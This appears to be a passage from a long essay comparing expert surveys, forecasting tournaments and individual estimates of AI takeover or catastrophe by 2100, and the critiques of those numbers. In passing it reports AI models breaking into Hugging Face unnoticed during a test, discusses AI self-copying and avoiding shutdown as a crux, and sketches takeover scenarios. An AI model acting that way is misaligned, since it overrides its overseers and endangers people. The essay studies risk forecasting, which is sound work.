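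The 2100 deadline still matters somewhat for people who expect a long delay between AGI and AI being able to take over. Alexander's median for the delay between AGI and the point at which humans can no longer stop AI is ten years, but he gives a 25% chance that the delay lasts more than 50. (Adding ten years to 2034 doesn't give his median date for that point, because medians of long-tailed quantities don't simply add. Lifland's medians for an Automated Coder and for AGI were once three years apart, although his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years.) If the delay is independent of when AGI arrives, Alexander's 75% chance of AGI by 2045 and 75% chance of a delay of at most 50 years imply at least a 56% chance that humans lose the ability to stop AI by 2095. The actual figure must be higher, because AGI could also arrive after 2045 and be followed by a short delay. But part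 of his 20% probably falls after 2100, as does some of the 7% that Christiano gave to AI systems that other AIs build later.

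## What expert panels and forecasting tournaments say about 2100

Surveys and tournaments collect estimates from people who write about AI risk, but also from economists, academic researchers and forecasters who might never have published one on their own. Many of them agree with Lifland that very capable AI will probably arrive this century, but most put the chance of disaster well below his 35%.

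### When the LEAP panel expects AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

The AGI forecasts mentioned at the start come from the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

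The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert's median year for that agreement was 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' overall probability, which is only about 40% by 2050, reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). That is halfway between the 50% they gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065:

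2050 + 15 × (62.5 − 50) / (75 − 50) = 2057.5

The overall probability therefore reaches 50% in roughly 2057. By the same method, it reaches 25% in about 2042. Both dates are approximate, partly because they are based on the assumption that the probability rises evenly between the quartiles.

The question is also about what panellists will agree on, and their agreement may lag behind the technology. A panellist who knows of one office occupation where AI still does worse than the best professionals can correctly answer that AGI does not exist, even if AI has already transformed the economy. A majority could also accept a system that falls short of the definition. Late agreement seems more likely than early agreement when the definition includes the word "every", so the panel's dates are probably somewhat later than its dates for AI that could replace most office workers.

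Another question in the same wave is closer to TAI. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at Level 8 in 2040, a 24% chance of being at Level 9 and an 11% chance of being at Level 10.

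Counting only the top two levels as transformative gives a 35% chance of TAI by 2040, and the superforecasters' answers give 31.5%. The experts' AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039 (80% × 25%). Part of the difference may come from comparing averages with medians. People who agree with Karnofsky that AI could transform the world before it matches humans at everything would also be expected to give TAI a higher probability than AGI.

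The panel had answered the Richter question nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Both increases are modest on this scale, where one level separates credit cards from electricity.

LEAP can also separate one person's doubt from disagreement between people, because panellists give ranges as well as best guesses. The total variation in a set of forecasts has two parts:

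total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty each account for roughly half of the total uncertainty across all the panel's questions. A chart of best guesses alone would therefore miss about half of it. Experts also disagree widely. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The lower and upper quartiles were 30% and 81%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

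### Deaths from AI under slow and rapid progress

In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, forecasters answered questions about an AI catastrophe, defined as AI directly causing the deaths, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of the period. In one version, they had to assume slow AI progress up to 2030, with AI as a capable assistant to human workers. In another, they had to assume rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

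The medians for these two scenarios come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The figures without a scenario come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the experts' 2030 and 2050 figures without a scenario.

| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
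|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no scenario | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

According to Insider.gr, both groups roughly doubled their estimates when they had to assume rapid progress. That would put the superforecasters' estimate at about 5% by 2100.

LEAP's scenarios also include a moderate one, and the other answers give a rough idea of the risk that goes with it. In 2025 the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that rapid progress best described what had happened, and 28% to say slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. If we treat these shares as probabilities and call the risk under moderate progress m:

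0.23 × 10% + 0.49 × m + 0.28 × 2% = 5%, so m = 4.4%

This result is sensitive to the shares. If experts now gave 35% to rapid progress and 20% to slow, m would be only 2.4%.

Treating the shares as probabilities is also questionable. Suppose every expert is certain that AI in 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The average expected share is then 23%, though nobody thinks a majority could choose "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute reported the shares as the chances of the scenarios but agreed to correct this after a reader objected, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

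The same critic, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), complained that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI by 2030. If so, the 2% is not an estimate for a world where AI stalls. The scenario also specifies events only up to 2030, so the 2% includes the danger from any AI that becomes powerful between then and 2100.

In the experts' unconditional forecasts, three of the five percentage points of risk come after 2050. This fits their dates for AGI but is very different from Shlegeris's estimate of about a 35% chance of takeover within ten years. Dividing the 5% by the 80% chance of AGI gives a risk of about 6% given AGI, close to MacAskill's implied 9% risk given TAI. The figure for catastrophes that AGI causes must be lower, since weaker AI could cause some of the deaths.

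Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters think AI will probably cause serious harm. They gave a 70% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. In Carlsmith's terms, they expect a warning shot but doubt that a far larger disaster will follow. Some forecasters wrote that smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters and the experts both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

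The median expert gave a 15% probability of a disaster of any kind by 2100 under rapid AI progress, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30% of the risk under slow progress. The panellists disagreed about whether AI risk can be separated from other risks. Some thought AI would soon play a part in every route to catastrophe, including war and engineered disease, while others considered those dangers large even without AI.

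All these forecasts predate OpenAI's disclosure in late July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Some panellists might answer differently now. In September the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard on which several leading language models forecast catastrophic risks in close to real time. The dashboard can reflect new events between surveys, but its models may have learned from the same human forecasts that it supplements.

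### What AI researchers and safety leaders answer

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, invites a wider range of people than LEAP, which uses a chosen panel of experts. For its latest survey, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses after excluding people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they answered in December 2024, but the results appeared only in September 2026.

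The general question, which set no deadline, asked how likely future AI progress is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey, apparently this one, as 1%, 10% and 25%, with some answers as high as 100%. Those high answers explain why the mean is almost twice the median.

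Researchers can give extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance and still, without contradiction, worry most about a much less severe harm that they consider very likely. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, and 46% had that much concern about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, where 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

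The researchers' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2042. It had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Their median date for automating all occupations was 2098.

The researchers' 2042 date is about 15 years before LEAP's overall 50% year, and they answered more than a year before the panel did. This is surprising because their milestone is harder to reach than LEAP's AGI and so should have the later date. It includes physical work, and the machines must be cheaper than people, while LEAP allows them to cost up to five times as much. LEAP's condition that panellists must agree may explain some of the gap. But one change of wording moved the researchers' own answer by 56 years, so a 15-year gap is poor evidence that they expect faster progress than the panel does.

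AI Impacts also warns that its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do may be overrepresented.

People who work on AI safety give higher estimates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting. They answered this question in February: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

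The question doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or a pandemic that wiped out humanity would count. One respondent put most of their probability on the effects of new technology in general, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others interpreted "disempowerment" in different ways. One gave less than 10% to extinction and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, though not necessarily a bad future. Another did not count a future in which humanity deliberately hands power to successors that share many of its values. The 25% is therefore an average of estimates for several different events.

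Their median date for AGI was 2033, and nobody's was later than 2045. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including manual ones. Respondents with earlier dates tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% (0.25²) of the variation in their risk estimates. Like the individual authors, they disagreed mostly about what happens once AGI arrives.

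The guest list favoured people who see a high risk and, as titotal pointed out in the comments, people who expect AGI soon. Another commenter said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared one set of views, then given them memos defending those views. An organiser agreed that the event selected people concerned about existential risk, but thought many had answered before reading the memos. The survey usefully records what this community believes. Its median is two and a half times the AI researchers' median on a fairly similar question.

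### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on simple surveys with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams and revised their answers over four stages. They also gave written explanations for their forecasts, and the organisers awarded prizes for good ones.

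The organisers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the best predictors scored highest. This gives people a reason to take the question seriously, but it rewards knowing other people's opinions. Participants with high scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cautions that the superforecasters did better only at predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

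The table gives the median probabilities for 2100 from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. It also includes figures that Hadshar cites from Metaculus, the open forecasting site, for similar events.

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Metaculus, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 12% | 2.13% | 3.99% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 1.9% |

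The tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction, and counted the deaths of 10% of humanity as a catastrophe only if they occurred within five years. Metaculus required the catastrophe to result from an AI "failure-mode", which may exclude deliberate misuse.

Forecasters disagreed far more than the medians suggest. A commenter on the safety leaders' survey calculated that, excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, estimates of the probability of extinction from AI among all the experts and superforecasters ranged from below one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

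Many participants thought that killing everyone would be far harder than killing a tenth of humanity. They argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little from the effort of finding them all. Others answered that an AI might not have to hunt anyone down, because it could use up resources that people need or make the planet uninhabitable.

LEAP's catastrophe question also sets the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity. Between 2022 and 2026, the superforecasters' median rose from 2.13% to 2.4%, while the experts' median fell from 12% to 5%. The two projects recruited different experts, and a group of 30 can easily have an unusual median, so the fall isn't evidence that experts have become less worried.

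After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for the same people without that assumption. For the experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. The overall risk must be at least as high as the part that comes from futures with AGI by 2070:

P(extinction) ≥ P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction | AGI by 2070)

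The superforecasters' answers are therefore consistent only if they gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at most about 22%, and the experts' only if they gave it at most 33%. These limits are rough because they come from group medians. The forecasts of LEAP's superforecasters now imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. If this group thought AGI was as dangerous as the tournament's superforecasters did, their catastrophe estimate should have risen much more than it has. They may expect people to handle AGI better, or they may consider LEAP's AGI less powerful than the tournament's, which had to replace human labour completely or transform the economy just as profoundly.

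*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that Cotra's model gives later dates for TAI when the tournament superforecasters' predictions of computing prices and spending replace her inputs. With their most conservative inputs, the model puts the probability of TAI by 2100 below 50%. The superforecasters expected spending to grow and prices to fall more slowly than Cotra did. By the time of that analysis, both sets of price predictions had already proved wrong, though Cotra's were closer.

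### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The institute then ran a study to find out why experts and superforecasters still disagreed after the tournament. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and people in effective altruism suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

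The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's position well, so misunderstanding was not what kept them from agreeing.

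The two groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. Dividing each group's risk estimate by these figures gives about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

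Much of the disagreement is about speed. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, and the sceptics gave 2450. Some sceptics thought that cognitive ability would not be enough without strong physical abilities, or that many less common tasks would still need people. If the sceptics are right, humans could remain in charge for centuries even after AI surpasses them at most office work.

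The two groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand-year horizon. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI will by then have caused extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. The sceptics' tiny estimate for 2100 therefore does not mean they expect AI to turn out well in the end, and many of them thought their own estimates worryingly high.

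Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar evaluator will find that AI has dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or roughly 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

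A question can reduce the expected gap only if the two groups disagree about how it will turn out. As explained earlier, a person who trusts their own reasoning expects their estimate to stay the same on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concerned group thinks there is a 60% chance that evaluators will find such capabilities by 2030. Its estimate would rise from 20% to 25% if they do and fall to 12.5% if they don't. The sceptics think the chance is only 20%, and their estimate would rise from 0.12% to 0.4% if evaluators find them and fall to 0.05% if they don't. Weighted by each group's own probabilities, the two possible results average out to its present estimate.

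An outsider who puts the chance at 40%, midway between the groups, expects the concerned group to end at 17.5% on average and the sceptics at 0.19%, which would shrink the gap from 19.9 percentage points to 17.3. Almost all of that change comes from the concerned group, because the sceptics can more than triple their estimate and still move by less than a third of a point. Measured in percentage points, nearly any good news about AI will seem to close more of the gap than bad news.

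It was also hard to find a question that mattered to both sides. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, while the sceptics would change their minds mainly in response to lethal new technologies or AI systems visibly seeking power. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

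One commenter on the results thought concerned people should take this failure to persuade seriously, because an argument that can't raise successful forecasters' estimates even to 1% or 2% is probably too weak to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. Another pointed out that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than predicting that history will continue. Both points are reasonable, but the sceptics' own estimates weaken the first. People who give a 30% chance to a terrible outcome over a thousand years have accepted much of the case for concern. They reject the claim that it will happen by 2100, and the historical record of slow change is more relevant to that claim.

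### How much of the difference comes from definitions

The examples from the start, a bloodless takeover and a terrorist's virus that kills half of humanity, show how much the questions differ.

| Question | Does the bloodless takeover count? | Does the virus count? | Median answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years (LEAP, 2026) | No | Probably | Experts 5%, superforecasters 2.4% |
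| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI (collaboration, 2023) | No | No | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
| Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI (AI researchers, 2024) | Probably | No | 10% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause (safety leaders, 2026) | Yes | No | 25% |

LEAP probably counts the virus, because its forecasters mentioned engineered diseases, autonomous weapons and AI-provoked nuclear escalation as well as uncontrolled AI. Samotsvety's 25% estimate was for misaligned takeover, so it counts the bloodless takeover but not the virus.

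The same people gave very different probabilities depending on the event they were asked about. In the tournament, the experts rated a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters rated it nearly six times as likely. But estimates differed even more between groups answering the same question. The experts' probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters', and the two sides of the collaboration differed by a factor of more than 160, though the organisers had chosen them for their disagreement.

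The collaboration defined unrecoverable collapse especially strictly, as world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. In a comment on the results, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that this covered only about a quarter of the existential risk he saw from AI takeover. He thought the economy would usually grow enormously after a takeover and the AIs would probably keep some humans alive. In one of his examples, AIs gain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything. He acknowledged that people might disagree about how bad that would be.

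The researchers replied that they had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but could not find a clear enough test for the loss of humanity's potential. Their concerned advisers had told them that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. Most of the concerned participants presumably agreed, because if they had all shared Greenblatt's view, a 20% estimate under the strict definition would have implied a total risk of about 80%.

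Differences in definition explain part of the gap between Lifland's 35% and the LEAP experts' 5%. Greenblatt's earlier estimate that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive gives a rough idea of how large that part is. Some takeovers could kill everyone and the rest just under a tenth of people. Even then, the takeovers that kill everyone would have to make up at least 44% of the total, because 0.44 × 100% + 0.56 × 10% is about 50%.

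Combining Lifland's 35% with Greenblatt's view of the deaths gives a probability of at least 15% or 16% for LEAP's catastrophe, provided that the deaths came within five years. This is about three times the median expert's estimate of 5%, which also includes disasters without a takeover. Someone who accepted both 35% for takeover and 5% for LEAP's catastrophe would have to believe that at least six out of seven takeovers would leave nine tenths of humanity alive.

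## How far such estimates can be tested

Lifland's 35% and MacAskill's 3% are estimates of the same event. Nobody can score them before 2100 unless a takeover happens first, and in that case the score would come too late to be useful.

A century without a takeover would also be only weak evidence about whose estimate was right. Suppose a reader in 2022 thought MacAskill and Lifland equally likely to have the right probability. MacAskill gave that outcome a 97% chance and Lifland gave it 65%, so the reader should end the century only 60% confident in MacAskill's number, because 97 / (97 + 65) is about 60%. A takeover would be stronger evidence, and should make the reader 92% confident in Lifland's.

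Forecasters normally show their skill by answering many questions. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If one forecaster gives each of twenty separate events a 35% chance and another gives each a 3% chance, the first expects about seven to happen and the second expects fewer than one. After twenty events, it would usually be clear whose estimate was closer, but there will be at most one permanent takeover. Researchers therefore look at how people did on short-range questions, or at how well they predict one another's forecasts.

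### The tournament's first results

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, many were short-range, and 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to four AI results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three results are scores on standard tests of language models.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
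|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But language models generally improved faster than expected, and that could explain all four results. Counted as a single result, they favour the experts by a factor of only about two to four.

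The experts also expected more from green technology than the superforecasters did, and this made them less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. People who work on a technology may simply tend to expect more from it, which happened to be right for AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

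Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This makes it hard to judge forecasts of takeover by short-range scores, since a rule that always predicts no change will score very well until a change occurs. Taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

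More recent forecasts of AI progress have also been too low. LEAP asked its panel in late 2025 about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

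That looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, but a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. At the time of the question, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and they had solved three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, which was too low, but this is weak evidence about how accurate the panel is on AI in general.

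### Whether accuracy over months carries over to decades

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of risk by 2100. Short-range accuracy therefore gives little reason to favor either the higher or the lower estimates.

The tournament report found that the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a commenter who quoted it in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Identical forecasts get the same score whatever happens, so the results through 2025 had little chance of showing which camp was right about 2100.

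Underestimating AI progress also does not prove that someone has underestimated the danger. When the tournament's superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was still only 1%. Correcting a mistake about when AGI arrives would raise their estimate several times over, but most of their disagreement with the concerned experts would remain.

There is little direct evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within about two years, and Hadshar notes limited evidence that their accuracy extends to long-range questions, technical fields like AI, or events unlike those of the past. Lifland judged that 30% to 50% of futurists' old predictions came true, but those were different people making a different kind of prediction. In *Improving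 Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say that better forecasting methods might bring modest gains, limited to the next one to five years, but they think even this could save a great many lives.

The institute plans to compare the participants' accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. One of the 2030 questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%. The answer will test forecasts over eight years, which is longer than the two years covered by the 2024 comparison but far short of the 78 years between the tournament and 2100.

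Some forecasters with excellent short-range records give higher risk estimates than the typical superforecaster. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that Samotsvety, Metaculus and Peter Wildeford were all more worried about AI, and that Scott Alexander had named all three among the strong performers after a forecasting contest. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that people in the same community influence one another. Still, these examples show that a good record alone is not an argument for a low estimate.

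### Scoring forecasters by how well they predict one another

Reciprocal scoring is a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to look carefully for the truth, the best way to match its median is to do the same.

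In one of their examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write zero without thinking, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all reach 500 million through careful modelling. Any of these would win the prize, so the scheme doesn't by itself favour careful work. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always works carefully, and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, their best choice is to work carefully too.

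The paper also has a more general model, in which people care about the truth as well as the prize. If a is how much a forecaster cares about the truth and b is the size of the reward for agreement, the best number to submit is:

(a × own estimate + b × expected average of the others) / (a + b)

The researchers assume that each forecaster has independent, unbiased information. A forecaster then expects the others' average to equal their own estimate, so under the formula they submit exactly what they believe. This assumption fails for AI risk, because people know that others disagree. Someone who believes 35%, expects the others to say 3% and cares equally about truth and agreement would submit 19%. If they cared three times as much about agreement as about truth, they would submit 11%.

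The 2022 tournament avoided this distortion because it scored participants only on their predictions of others' answers. But a participant who privately put extinction at 50% could get a perfect score by predicting that the superforecasters would say 0.38% and the experts 3%. Trusting that participant's own forecast because of the score would require separate evidence that good scores go with accurate forecasts.

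That step matters a lot for the tournament's results. The table compares the medians for 2100 among all participants with those among the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score.

| Event by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top-scoring superforecasters | All AI experts | Top-scoring AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

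If the people who best predict others' forecasts (those with the highest reciprocal scores) are also the best at predicting the future, the experts' 3% estimate for extinction should probably be below 0.3%. But the last column comes from only five people. Hadshar reports that reciprocal scores correlate with short-range accuracy, but that nobody knows whether they also correlate with long-range accuracy.

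The main experimental support for the method comes from very short-range questions. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast ten quantities, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. They analysed forecasts from 1,284 people, randomly assigned to three groups. The first group could win prizes for real accuracy, the second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of answers, the first group did slightly better.

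The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder when useful information is available, but not what happens when careful people look at the same facts and still disagree. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes for real accuracy, which gave them a reason to try to predict the actual outcome on 30 June. A panel's estimates for 2100 can't be scored against the outcome while they are still useful. If the whole panel shares a mistaken belief about AI, reciprocal scoring will reward members for predicting the answers that belief leads to.

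### Five per cent or one in 15 million

Short-range tests and reciprocal scores both assume that a person's answer reflects a stable belief. A public survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 tournament report casts doubt on this, at least for the general public. The median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage. When respondents were asked for odds and given examples of very unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

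The second version changed two things at once, so it isn't clear which one mattered. In the discussion of the institute's announcement, one commenter blamed percentages, because people associate them with numbers between 1 and 99. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might write 1% or 5% without meaning 1 in 100 or 1 in 20. Another commenter suspected the examples, since people who see a list of tiny probabilities may be prompted to give a tiny answer. They discussed separating the two effects by giving one group percentages with very unlikely examples and another group odds with ordinary ones, such as a die landing on five.

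An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers. The employee expected it to be smaller for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first commenter agreed but pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change an estimate by a factor of 750. A researcher who helped write a report on LEAP has since said in a forum comment that the panel's surveys include tests of how wording affects the answers.

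Surveys of the public also disagree even when their wording differs less drastically. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in its own earlier survey, the median American gave about a 15% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. The tournament's public sample gave 2%.

Wording probably matters most for people who think takeover is very unlikely, because they have no clear idea whether that means one in a hundred or one in a million. Someone who thinks takeover is about as likely as rolling a one or a two on a die would have little reason to write 1 in 3 million just because the question asked for odds. The survey result is therefore a reason to doubt the exact size of low estimates, but only a weak reason to lower Lifland's 35%. It also lends some support to titotal's complaint about the individual steps, because forecasters give a percentage for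 each step, and that format invites answers in the middle of the scale.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers in policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), gives the most detailed argument that governments should ignore such estimates. They begin by arguing that a government owes its citizens a justification that reasonable people can examine for any policy that limits their freedom, especially if it burdens some groups more than others. If the two researchers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for their evidence. Their example of a policy that needs such a justification is a restriction on publishing AI models for anyone to download and modify.

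Past cases can sometimes provide this justification. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is precise enough to sell insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the usual comparisons for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's results support them on precision, since his combined estimate for extinction changed more than a hundredfold depending on the type of average he used.

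A reliable theory could take the place of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers can count small impacts, work out how much rarer large ones are, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to do so. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a forecast like Cotra's, which compares computers with brains. Narayanan and Kapoor consider its assumptions much weaker than those behind asteroid estimates, and the forecast doesn't address loss of control.

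"AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" argues that these estimates rest on personal judgement and calls them "feelings dressed up as numbers". It cites the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts still put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Their written explanations speculated about what AI might do but contained hardly any quantitative models.

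Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons to doubt that a good track record justifies trusting a forecaster who can't explain their judgement. Skill at ordinary questions may not transfer to unique ones, and mistakes about rare events barely affect scores. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling them apart with the logarithmic score, another standard measure, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

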